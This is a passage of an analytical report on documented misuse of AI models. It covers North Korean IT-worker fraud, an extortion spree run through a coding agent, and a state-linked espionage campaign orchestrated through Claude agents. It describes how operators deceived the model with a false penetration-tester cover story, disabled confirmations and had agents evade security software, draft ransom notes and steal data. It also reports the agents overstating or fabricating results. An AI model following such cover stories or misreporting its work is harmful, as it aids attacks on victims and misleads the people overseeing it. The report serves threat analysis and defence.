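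In June 2025, OpenAI published a second case study under the same title. The users had begun to automate résumé writing, using job descriptions and persona profiles to produce tailored applications in bulk. OpenAI thought there were two kinds of operator. A core group ran the scheme, recruited helpers and researched how to make a company laptop seem to be in the right country. Contractors, some of them apparently in Africa, filled in applications and asked the core group about their pay.

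OpenAI could not tell how many of these applications succeeded. It did point out that the workers had exposed every step of their process to one company by using ChatGPT throughout. An employer sees only one applicant and a job site only one profile, but OpenAI could see the same people write the résumé, invent the referee and recruit the person who would receive the laptop.

### The scheme in 2026

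The workers continued after these account bans, and government and industry reports from 2026 describe wider use of both AI and hired people. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews and relied on a laptop farm in the United States. In September, TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reported that another security company, Huntress, had found that North Koreans were now seeking jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing. They used AI tools, stolen identities and forged documents.

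The FBI's October 2026 announcement focused on the people North Korean teams hired. Dozens of teams were paying Americans to appear on camera, do interviews, ship packages and take drug tests for them. The teams had spread their laptops across more, smaller laptop farms so that they would lose fewer in a single police raid. Increasingly, they also got jobs and then passed the work to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries, for a fraction of the salary.

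Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), has only one case in its section on scams and fraud, about a Chinese network of dating apps. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, and by then the North Korean worker scheme was neither, so its absence from the section doesn't show that the workers had stopped using Claude.

### Whether the workers needed AI

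Anthropic's boldest claim was that the workers had a "complete dependency on AI" and did not appear able to write code, debug problems or communicate professionally without Claude. It concluded that AI had removed a bottleneck. North Korea could previously send out only as many workers as its universities had trained, but now it could use people with few skills, and each of them could probably hold several jobs at once.

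Anthropic inferred from chat logs that the workers depended on language models, but such logs are a poor guide to what someone can do unaided. People often ask for help with work they could do themselves. Anthropic sells coding tools to professional programmers who can code without them, and these programmers' logs would also be full of requests about website components and debugging.

Some of the simulated prompts are equally hard to interpret. The questions about Outlook and the picnic suggest someone who has never worked in a Western office, but an excellent programmer from Pyongyang might not have either. Another prompt is about how to run Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers. Experienced engineers also ask such questions. Very basic questions, such as how to check whether a programming language is installed, best support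 Anthropic's view, but Anthropic did not report how common they were or how many users asked them.

It is also unclear who wrote the prompts. OpenAI had already noticed contractors among its users, and the FBI later described hired freelancers at every stage. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments warned that a team often operates a single worker's account, so the person an employer deals with may change with the time of day. The beginner in Anthropic's logs may therefore have been a freelancer or the weakest member of a team, and workers who needed no help would not have appeared in those logs.

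Other evidence suggests that many of the workers have technical skills. The governments that issued the July 2026 alert wrote that the workers "often possess high-level skills in IT-related work". The Wang network was placing workers by about 2021, before any chatbot could have done their jobs. Sanctions monitors also think that IT workers were probably behind the theft of $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from the online game Munchables in 2024. The thieves exploited the code that controlled the game's money, then struggled to launder what they stole. 38 North interprets this as a sign that the thieves were better at software development than at professional cybercrime.

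A newer, less skilled group that depends on AI could still exist alongside the older one. Applications for sales and healthcare jobs would fit that idea, since a programmer's training is not much use in sales. But an application doesn't show that the applicant could keep the job, and the teams could also hire freelancers with the right background.

No one has measured how many more workers or jobs AI made possible. A good test would compare similar workers with and without a model, and Anthropic's account bans came close to creating that comparison. If the workers depended on Claude, many should have struggled or lost their jobs soon after the bans, unless they switched to another model. Anthropic did not report what happened to them and could not directly observe their employers.

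The revenue estimates cannot fill this gap. The Treasury's figure for 2024 is higher than the UN's range for a typical year, but the two come from different bodies, and the growth of remote work would have helped the scheme even without language models. The FBI also offers another explanation for how workers hold several jobs at once, which is that they pay other people to help. Freelancers in countries such as Pakistan can do a programmer's work for much less than a US salary, as can a Claude subscription.

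The evidence does support the smaller claim that the workers used AI for a large amount of daily programming and that it helped them hide poor English. The July 2026 alert lists awkward, machine-translated language in a profile as a warning sign, but also cautions that North Koreans may use language models to write convincing text. Employers can therefore rely less on this easy check, whether or not the applicant can code.

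### Why the threat models did not cover it

The developers knew about this use of their models fairly early. Google's report on the North Koreans' cover letters and OpenAI's first case study both came out before Anthropic published its tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The published safety frameworks did not include this pathway, even though the companies' own investigators had seen it.

Developers' threat models missed this use partly because developers tested for dangerous abilities. The workers needed a model that could build a web page, explain an error message and write a polite email. Developers want their models to be good at these tasks because customers pay for them, and a capability threshold low enough to flag the workers' use would have flagged every competent chatbot.

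Developers also tend to look for harm in what a user asks. Here, the harm came from facts outside the conversation. The user was not the person the employer thought it had hired, and most of the salary went to a government under sanctions. The same request for help with a settings page would be harmless from someone else. Some requests were more revealing, such as those for excuses about logging in from the wrong country. But most of the activity Anthropic counted was programming, and the text of a programming request would rarely reveal any of this.

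Anthropic's 2026 report describes a similar case, in which a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. These invented people talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic wrote that the deception and the way the studio made money from it were "not visible from inside any exchange". As with the North Korean workers, someone outside the chat was paying for something false.

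The worker scheme also spans several of the risk categories that developers use. It starts as employment fraud and identity theft, and the payments violate sanctions. Once hired, the worker can log in to the company's network without hacking anything. In early 2024, a worker placed through the Wang network took files on export-controlled military technology from a defense contractor in California. The FBI believes such workers almost always copy company data, because most of them must record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. Some also extort their employers.

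Experts on North Korea also disagree about how to classify the scheme. 38 North criticized the sanctions monitors for treating the workers as an extension of the country's hacking groups, which in its view obscures that they are also a business with its own finances and organization. AI developers had done the opposite, covering fraud under one set of rules and hacking under another. To model this pathway properly, a developer would need to include both the workers' steady income and their occasional thefts.

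The scheme is also small by the standards of a safety framework. Even if AI were responsible for all of the $800 million the Treasury counted for 2024, that would be less than one percent of OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm. However, the money helps to pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons. Developers test whether a model can give someone the technical knowledge to build such a weapon, but their threat models did not include a model helping to earn the money for one. A framework that included every indirect contribution would be unworkable, since almost any paid work could fund something terrible. Leaving out indirect contributions except those to a known state program with a known purpose would be easier to defend.

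Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies covered the scheme, and both companies banned the accounts they found, which OpenAI said numbered in the dozens in its case. But the accounts were hard to find. Anthropic needed outside reporting to begin its investigation, and by then most of the use it saw was consistent with people who already had jobs.

After the data-extortion case in the same report, Anthropic began building a classifier, an automated filter, to detect that type of activity. For the North Korean workers, it instead improved its system for matching accounts against known indicators of such groups, which recognizes the user rather than the request. This approach can work very early. In October 2024, automated checks banned accounts from a separate North Korean malware campaign before they sent any prompts. It works less well against workers whose internet addresses and identities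 are new.

Filtering users by their behavior would risk harming legitimate users. Suppose that 5,000 of these workers are among 10 million programmers who use a chatbot. A filter that caught all 5,000 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or twenty for every North Korean. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it concentrates on the patterns of threat actors to avoid disrupting everyday users. The FBI similarly warns employers that no single sign is reliable, that many of the signs are innocent on their own, and that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of harming legitimate remote workers.

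## Data extortion run through a coding agent, summer 2025

The first case in Anthropic's August 2025 report involved a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organizations, steal their data and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic, which labels the criminal GTG-2002, counted at least 17 affected organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal had the agent run commands inside the victims' networks, whereas the North Korean workers had mostly asked Claude for help that any employee might want.

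Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking". The name echoes "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets an AI model write it. Claude Code works in a computer's terminal, where it can write and run programs.

### What the agent did at each stage

The operator, GTG-2002, first gave Claude Code a standing instruction file, which programmers use to avoid explaining a project again in every session. The file falsely described the user as a security tester working for companies under official support contracts. Companies do hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a model cannot check a contract. The file also gave the operator's preferred methods and how to prioritize targets. Anthropic published only a mock-up of the file, with labels in place of the technical content.

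The agent then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach a company network from outside. It looked for vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic described the targeting as opportunistic. The operator seems to have attacked whichever organizations had weak gateways, which would explain why the victims had so little in common.

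Inside a network, the agent looked for the most important machines, such as databases and the servers that manage logins, and collected passwords. During the break-in, it also advised the operator on how to gain more privileges and reach other machines. When security software interfered, the agent rewrote the attack tools and disguised them as ordinary Microsoft programs. If one disguise failed, it offered another.

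The stolen material included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defense documents. Claude Code helped extract it and then organized it, pulling out thousands of individual records. Sorting matters in this kind of crime because a thief may steal years of a company's email and accounts, and then has to find the few files the company would pay to keep private.

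The agent based its demand on what the victim could afford, which it worked out from the victim's financial records. It also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the theft: blackmailing the organization, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing individuals whose details appeared in the data. One of Anthropic's mock-ups seems to be based on a nonprofit. It lists the organization's budget, cash, endowment, salaries and donors, and includes an option to threaten the major donors separately.

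Finally, the agent drafted ransom notes that quoted the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees and made threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes appeared on victims' machines during startup, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay before the penalties rose. In a second mock-up, addressed to a defense manufacturer, the writer threatens to send the files to export regulators, competitors and newspapers. The writer promises to delete the data and provide a security assessment if the victim pays.

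GTG-2002 threatened to publish stolen data and did not encrypt anything. A company with good backups can often recover from ordinary ransomware without paying, but backups can't stop an attacker from publishing what it stole.

### How much the operator decided

Anthropic wrote in August that the operator had used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to enter a network and which data to take. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*.

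Three months later, Anthropic described the case more modestly. It wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the actor had started from compromised VPNs and that humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The emphasis may have changed partly because GTG-2002 was the company's most striking case in August, but by November Anthropic was using it as a baseline for comparison with a more automated campaign.

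Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can choose the victim, approve the way in and decide when to move on while the agent does the work in between. Anthropic's mocked-up session summaries fit this division. They mention access details the user supplied, targets the user gave up on, and an instruction to go on to the next victim. They also show that the user had disabled confirmations, so the user probably did not approve every command.

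Anthropic's two accounts of how the break-ins began are hard to reconcile. In August, the company credited the agent with finding vulnerable gateways, but in November it wrote that the intrusions began with gateways someone had already compromised, and it did not say who. If the operator bought that access or obtained it without Claude, the agent did less of the early work than the August account suggests.

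Even the modest version of the case contradicts the 2024 picture of a model that advises while a person acts, because GTG-2002's agent operated on victims' machines. That direct action was new, and it is different from using a model widely across the attack lifecycle. Over nine months, a Chinese group described in the same August report used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of a standard catalog of attack techniques, and appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Yet Anthropic described Claude's role there as that of an adviser, programmer and analyst.

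The related assumption, that a person directs the operation until a model can run all of it, came through this case largely intact.

### How skilled the operator was

Some accounts of GTG-2002 present the operator as a beginner. Drawing on Anthropic's report, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) described a criminal "with limited technical skills" who supplied a cover story and then watched the agent work. But Anthropic called the same person "a sophisticated cybercriminal" when it announced the report, and used the phrase "only basic coding skills" for a different person, who sold ransomware.

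Klein's remarks to The Verge also concern skilled people. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that a sophisticated actor who would once have needed a team can now work alone with an agent's help. He is describing one competent intruder doing the work of several, which doesn't imply that anyone can become an intruder.

The instruction file supports Klein's reading. Even the redacted mock-up has sections on finding user accounts and collecting passwords, a seven-step routine for each new network, and a list of more advanced techniques. Anthropic wrote that these were the operator's preferred methods. A beginner could have copied such a list from a training course or had a model write it, so the file is not proof of expertise. But Anthropic gave no example of this operator failing at a task without Claude, which is the kind of evidence needed to call the operator low-skilled.

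Anthropic partly caused the confusion. In its discussion of GTG-2002, the company wrote that AI can provide "instant expertise", so investigators can no longer assume that a complex attack comes from a sophisticated attacker. GTG-2002 is a poor example of this because the attacker was quite possibly skilled. Someone who saw only the 17 break-ins might have guessed that a skilled team was responsible, and would have been wrong that it was a team.

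### The ransomware seller

A better example is GTG-5004, a seller based in the United Kingdom who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller used Claude to develop the software and to market it. Anthropic listed three products:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| The ransomware program alone | $400 |
| A full kit, with a control panel for managing victims | $800 |
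| A tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software | $1,200 |

In this business model, called ransomware-as-a-service, the developer sells or rents out the software and the buyers carry out the attacks. The seller posted video demonstrations and claimed that the products were for education and research only, while promoting them on forums used by criminals.

According to Anthropic, the software encrypted files on a victim's computer and on shared drives, deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery, and used several techniques to avoid detection. Without Claude, the seller did not appear able to write or fix the encryption, the detection-avoidance features or the code that manipulates Windows. Early versions had basic encryption and evasion. As the seller kept prompting, later versions could prevent recovery, and the latest added better ways to deliver the program and control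 it remotely.

Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from their use of Claude, as it had with the North Korean workers, and the inference has the same weakness. The August report contains a counterexample, a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malware yet showed strong knowledge of Windows internals. This developer and the seller might have seemed equally dependent if Anthropic had looked only at how much code Claude wrote for each. To distinguish them, Anthropic had to judge what each person understood, and it published little of the evidence for that judgment.

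The evidence of low skill is still stronger for the ransomware seller than for GTG-2002. Anthropic named components that the seller could not build or repair, and it thought the finished product was too complex for the seller to have made alone. GTG-2002's operator, by contrast, supplied the methods that the agent used. An analyst who saw only the ransomware and not the seller's chats would probably have thought an experienced programmer wrote it. By September 2026, Anthropic was telling investigators that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

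The amount of harm the seller did is unknown. Anthropic did not report how many sales the seller made or any attack that used the software. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware, however, appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude producing the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Anthropic took this as a sign that the malware might be in use, although developers can also upload their own work to see whether antivirus programs catch it.

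The seller's income is a poor measure of the danger. Each sale brought in little money, and the seller would have needed about 7,000 sales of the most expensive product to collect $8.5 million. But each buyer of the $800 kit could attack many companies, and Claude's developer would see none of those attacks, because the buyers could run the finished program without Claude.

### What outsiders could check

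Nearly everything known about both cases comes from Anthropic. The Japan Times (2025) and Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) repeated the company's findings without quoting a victim or the police. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* added a little from Klein, who thought the hacker was an individual outside the United States. Anthropic declined to identify all the victims, so its account is hard to match to known breaches. The company shared technical indicators with the authorities, but no arrest or charge appears to have followed.

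The published dates also conflict. In August, Anthropic wrote that the 17 organizations had been affected in "just the last month", and Security Boulevard placed the campaign in July. In its November report, Anthropic dated the findings to June. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, and Jackson and colleagues put it in early 2025. A long operation with one busy month would fit most of these dates. The operation's length affects any claim about speed, since 17 victims over three months would average fewer than six a month.

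The number of victims is also less certain than most coverage suggested. Anthropic described the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations, but did not explain how it counted them or how many of the break-ins it had confirmed with the victims. In its November report on a different group that used the same tool, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. If investigators relied on Claude's own summaries of the summer attacks, some of the 17 compromises may have been less complete than Claude reported.

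Security researchers' published reactions were less skeptical than this. Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, accepted the account, called it "scary" and saw a significant improvement over what had been possible a few years earlier. His readers raised doubts. One suggested that Anthropic might be overselling its agent, since AI companies benefit when their products look powerful. The same reader found the report vague about what the agent had done and asked whether the ransomware worked at all. These questions are fair, but they apply more to the ransomware seller, for whom Anthropic reported no victims, than to GTG-2002, for which it described stolen files and specific demands.

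Claims about AI-written ransomware called for some caution in 2025. The security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* recounts that ESET learned two days later that the program was a university prototype. A doctoral student, Md Raz, and his colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack for someone with no coding knowledge. ESET was right about what the program could do but had misjudged who was using it, which is seldom clear from a malware sample alone.

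### The sums and the thresholds

GTG-2002 demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. If all 17 organizations had paid, the operator would have collected about $1.3 million at $75,000 each, or $8.5 million at $500,000 each. Anthropic did not report any payments, so the operator may have earned nothing. Gizmodo called the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted crime to date, but wrote in the same article that it was unclear how much the hacker had extorted or how many victims had paid.

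Extortionists can receive far less than they demand. In a separate case, Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to taking part in extorting customers of an American cloud company. Between February and October 2024, his group used stolen logins to reach the data of at least 165 customers, according to the Justice Department. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the conspirators took more than $2.5 million in ransom payments, or about $15,000 for each customer whose data they reached. At that rate, GTG-2002 would have received about $260,000 from 17 victims.

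Moucka's case also helps test claims about what AI added. His group breached about 18 customers a month, roughly GTG-2002's pace, and neither account of the case mentions AI. The comparison is inexact because several people worked together and all their victims kept data with one provider, so the group could reuse the same method. GTG-2002 was apparently one person attacking 17 different networks, which takes more work per victim. Criminals could already hit many victims quickly, so the agent probably contributed by doing that extra work.

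OpenAI's safety framework puts severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reaching even $100 billion, which is below that range, would take almost 12,000 sprees of $8.5 million each, with every victim paying in full.

Ransom is only part of the damage, however. Anthropic estimated in May 2025 that an attack requiring cleanup costs a large company from $1 million to tens of millions. Seventeen such attacks would cost $17 million at $1 million each and $340 million at $20 million each. These totals probably overstate the costs here, since some victims were religious institutions and emergency services rather than large companies. Even $340 million would be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's figure. The totals also exclude the value to patients of keeping their medical records private and the consequences of losing export-controlled weapons documents.

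Other developers' thresholds would have excluded the case for different reasons. Jackson and colleagues compared the published cyber thresholds. Amazon's requires a model to help a moderately skilled attacker find new, valuable software flaws and automate their use, and Anthropic described no new flaws in GTG-2002's campaign. Microsoft's covers help for attackers of low or medium skill, but only if the attacks are highly disruptive or destructive, whereas GTG-2002 copied files and made threats. Meta's thresholds are based on outcomes and include large-scale fraud, but extortion is a different crime. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds like these have weak links to evidence about real attacks, and this case is consistent with that criticism.

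The assumption that many small thefts matter less than one large attack depends on how many people can do what GTG-2002 did, though a single spree does not disprove it. Someone who repeated GTG-2002's month of extortion for a year would demand about $100 million, so about a thousand such people could together demand $100 billion. There may never be a thousand, and most victims would not pay. But a shortage of capable intruders with enough free time used to limit the total, and an agent that does a team's work weakens that limit. The same August report included a chatbot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent option. None of those users could come near a catastrophic threshold alone. Anthropic expected operations like GTG-2002's to become more common, and by 2026 it was disrupting several extortion groups that used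 Claude.

### A pathway Anthropic had listed

Anthropic's system card from May 2025 had already listed the pathway that GTG-2002 followed, a rise in small attacks by unskilled criminals. So the company had either judged its models incapable of enabling such attacks or considered the harm too small to affect a release.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic underestimated the models. Within weeks or months of the system card, an operator was using Claude to automate much of an extortion campaign, the step Anthropic had described as the barrier. But Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the operator used. If the operation ran for more than three months, part of it may have relied on a model older than Claude Opus 4. Outsiders therefore cannot use the campaign to show that a particular published test result was wrong.

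The evidence is clearer that Anthropic considered the harm too small. The system card lists ransomware among "sub-catastrophic risks", and seventeen extortion attempts are consistent with its conclusion that the models lacked catastrophic hacking abilities.

The tests also had little to do with some of the agent's most useful work. For each of 17 victims, it read the accounts, judged what the victim could pay and wrote a frightening extortion letter. These tasks require no hacking ability, but for a lone extortionist they may have been as much of a bottleneck as the break-in.

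Part of the failure lay in the safeguards rather than the threat model. The cover story was plausible in the early stages, since a hired tester also scans gateways and collects passwords, but a tester would have no reason to price a client's secrets or threaten its donors. In Anthropic's mock-ups of the session summaries, extortion is openly listed among the user's aims, and the agent continued anyway. If the real sessions were similar, Claude could have recognized the extortion at that point without having to see through the cover story.

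Anthropic detected the operation through account monitoring and banned the accounts, but only after the operator had reached at least 17 organizations. Its investigators apparently found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts look for suspicious activity without waiting for an automated alert.

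## How the September 2025 espionage campaign worked

In September 2025, hackers used an automated system built around Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, mostly without success. Anthropic, which labels the group GTG-1002, attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and published its findings on November 13. The hackers chose the targets and approved a few steps in each intrusion, while Claude agents did most of the work in between. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers have disputed some of its conclusions.

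### Detection and investigation

An automated monitoring system flagged the activity in mid-September, and Anthropic's analysts began investigating immediately. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, described the investigation under oath in December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring includes classifiers that detect hacking and also pattern-matching rules like those security companies use to recognize malware. Graham did not specify which of them flagged the activity.

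Graham testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. When a congressman asked why this had taken so long, Graham replied that the attackers were well resourced and had worked hard to avoid detection.

The investigation took another ten days. The group had spread its work over many accounts, and Anthropic banned each account as it found it, so some operators may have had access for more than three weeks after the attacks began. Anthropic also alerted affected organizations and the authorities, and shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data the campaign generated.

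### Targets and attribution

The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven.

Some accounts confuse targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the hackers breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic gave that figure for attempted breaches. At the December hearing, a congressman described the campaign as an attack on US organizations. Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", which could include American companies, though Graham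 did not say so.

Anthropic expressed high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic's November report did not explain why. But Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added in December that they also paused for lunch at the usual time in China.

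The working hours are weak evidence, because they would fit anyone with an office job in that time zone and a careful impostor could imitate them. The targets are weak evidence too, because many intelligence services would be interested in chemical manufacturers and foreign governments. The infrastructure is probably the best evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there were other indications he could not discuss. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a standard catalog of attack techniques, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus", although its entry relies on Anthropic's account. China rejected the accusation, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

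### The system around the model

GTG-1002 built a scaffold (Anthropic calls it a framework) that could run many Claude agents at once. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the operation and required the most human work. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start the agents.

The framework's orchestration layer coordinated the agents. It divided each intrusion into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing a password or extracting data, and gave them to separate agents. It also recorded the progress of each intrusion, managed the move from one phase to the next, and combined the results of different sessions.

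These records mattered because a language model has no access to earlier sessions unless the software around it supplies the information. In an invented example, one agent finds a login page at a chemical company on Monday, and another finds an employee's password on Wednesday. Neither has seen the other's work, but the framework has stored both results and can have a third agent try the password on the page. The operators could also stop work and resume days later without reconstructing what had happened. Because the framework kept separate records for each target, it could run several intrusions at once without mixing them up.

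The agents used other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to software and data. A business might use MCP to let a chatbot check a calendar or search a customer database. GTG-1002 used it to let the agents run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser and analyze code.

Most of the programs the group used were commodity tools, including network scanners, password crackers and software for attacking databases, many of which security testers also use. Anthropic found little custom malware, and the group's own code mainly connected existing tools to Claude. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

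Anthropic concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary tools, so this kind of attack could spread quickly. The second claim follows only partly from the first, because anyone can download the tools, but GTG-1002 also needed people who could build the framework. Anthropic did not report how many people worked on it or for how long. The method would spread much faster if someone sold or leaked a working framework, because other attackers could then skip the hardest step, which is building one.

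The report is also unclear about how much of the planning Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system that broke each attack into tasks. The next describes it as "an execution engine within a larger automated system", in which separate logic managed the phases. Both could be true if a lead agent planned the tasks and ordinary software kept the records. But if ordinary software determined the order of the attack, its programmers had made many of the strategic decisions before the campaign started. Those decisions would not appear in any count of how often a person intervened.

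### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases, from the choice of a target to the final paperwork.

**Choosing targets.** People did most of the work in this phase. An operator entered the name of an organization or its network, and the framework set agents to work on several targets at once. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Without that deception, Claude's training should have led it to refuse.

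During reconnaissance, the agents examined each target's systems, recorded which services were running and how users logged in, and looked for possible weaknesses. They cataloged hundreds of services and access points. In one of the successful intrusions, they also mapped the internal network and identified its most valuable systems, such as databases.

The operators gave almost no guidance during this work, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing the target's defenses until a person had reviewed its list of findings.

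**Finding and using a weakness.** Anthropic gave a timed example of this phase. The agents scanned a target and found a known type of flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. They researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and produced a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack. The agents then used the code to enter the network and began looking for internal services and administrators' pages. This took the agents one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

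In this example, the operator gave approval fairly late. Before the operator decided whether to proceed with the intrusion, the agents had already found a way in, written the attack code and tested it, apparently against the target's own systems.

**Collecting credentials and moving through the network.** The agents gathered passwords and digital certificates, then tested which systems each one opened and what level of access it gave. They used these credentials to reach databases, internal services and logs, and mapped how the systems were connected.

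The report gives two versions of the human role in this phase. According to its overview, an operator had to authorize the use of stolen credentials. In its description of the phase, an operator reviewed the credentials, but authorization was required only for "particularly sensitive systems". Under the second version, the agents could move through much of a network without human authorization.

According to Anthropic, Claude acted most autonomously when collecting and sorting data. When the operators attacked one technology company, they had Claude search its databases and other systems, pick out proprietary information and sort it by value to an intelligence service.

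In the second timed example, which comes from this phase, the agents logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out how it was organized, and extracted account details and scrambled passwords. They identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a hidden account so that the group could return later. They then downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. These steps took two to six hours. An operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final choice of data to take.

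The operator's approval again came after much of the harm. By then, the agents had copied the contents of the database and created the hidden account, and Anthropic lists no separate approval for either step. It is less clear whether the data had already left the victim's network. MITRE interprets Anthropic's description to mean that the agents gathered the files in one place before sending them out. If so, the operator could still have prevented the theft.

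Throughout the campaign, the agents kept organized notes on the services they discovered, the credentials and data they collected, the techniques they used and the progress of each attack. They needed no approval to do this. The notes let one operator take over from another and helped the group decide what to do next. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its continuing access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Those teams may not have used Claude, so Anthropic could have lost sight of some intrusions at that point.

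### How often a person stepped in

The operators had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with a person stepping in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Critics have questioned what the 80% to 90% figure means.

In this estimate, "campaign" probably means the attack on one target, since the full report describes operators starting campaigns by entering a target. Attacks on 30 targets could then have involved up to 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably lower, because most of the attacks failed and many may never have reached the later approvals. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defense, leaves out "per hacking campaign" and gives four to six decision points alongside about thirty targets, so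 a reader could easily conclude that people made only six decisions in the whole operation.

The two timed examples give a better idea of how many tasks one person could supervise at once. If shorter runs got shorter reviews, the operator spent one minute reviewing every 24 to 30 minutes of agent work in the exploitation example and every 18 to 24 minutes in the database example. At those rates, one person could in theory supervise about 20 such tasks. The number would fall to six if each hour of work took ten minutes to review. These estimates leave out the time needed to build and maintain the framework, and the two examples may not be typical.

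Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. Neither explained how the company had calculated the estimate.

Anthropic also used the speed of the campaign as evidence that people were not directing each action. At the peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected this the next day. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing instructions, but on its own it shows only that the work was automated, since a simple script can also send requests quickly. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text. This is more informative about what the model was doing, because it suggests that Claude was analyzing stolen material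 instead of writing explanations for someone to read.

The operators may have stepped in because the attack required it or as a precaution. Graham presented the approvals as a limitation of the attack, which "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. But a spy agency might want a person to decide whether to enter a foreign ministry's network even if an agent could do so alone, because discovery could have diplomatic consequences. If the approvals were mainly a precaution, the group could have removed some of them without a better model.

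Anthropic wrote that the September attack was larger than that summer's data-extortion campaign, but that people intervened in it much less often. It did not publish a count of interventions for the summer campaign, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### False results

Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. It also presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude reported success when it had failed.

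Anthropic published no error rate, and its descriptions of the problem vary. According to the November report, Claude "frequently" overstated its findings but only "occasionally" fabricated data. Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", citing false credentials among his examples. The difference would matter to an attacker, who can still use an exaggerated finding but not an invented one.

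The operators had to check everything Claude claimed, and Graham testified that this made the campaign less effective. False passwords would have been easy to catch, because they fail at login and the framework tested many credentials automatically. Judging whether a document is secret is harder, because it requires knowing what the organization has already made public. Missed weaknesses would be harder still to notice, because when an agent wrongly reports that a system is secure, the operator has no finding to check.

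The review times in Anthropic's examples seem too short for so much checking. An operator can read a report's conclusions in two minutes but can hardly verify several hours of work in that time. The framework may have done most of the checking, as it did when it confirmed that the attack code worked. Operators may also have spent time on corrections that Anthropic did not include in its examples.

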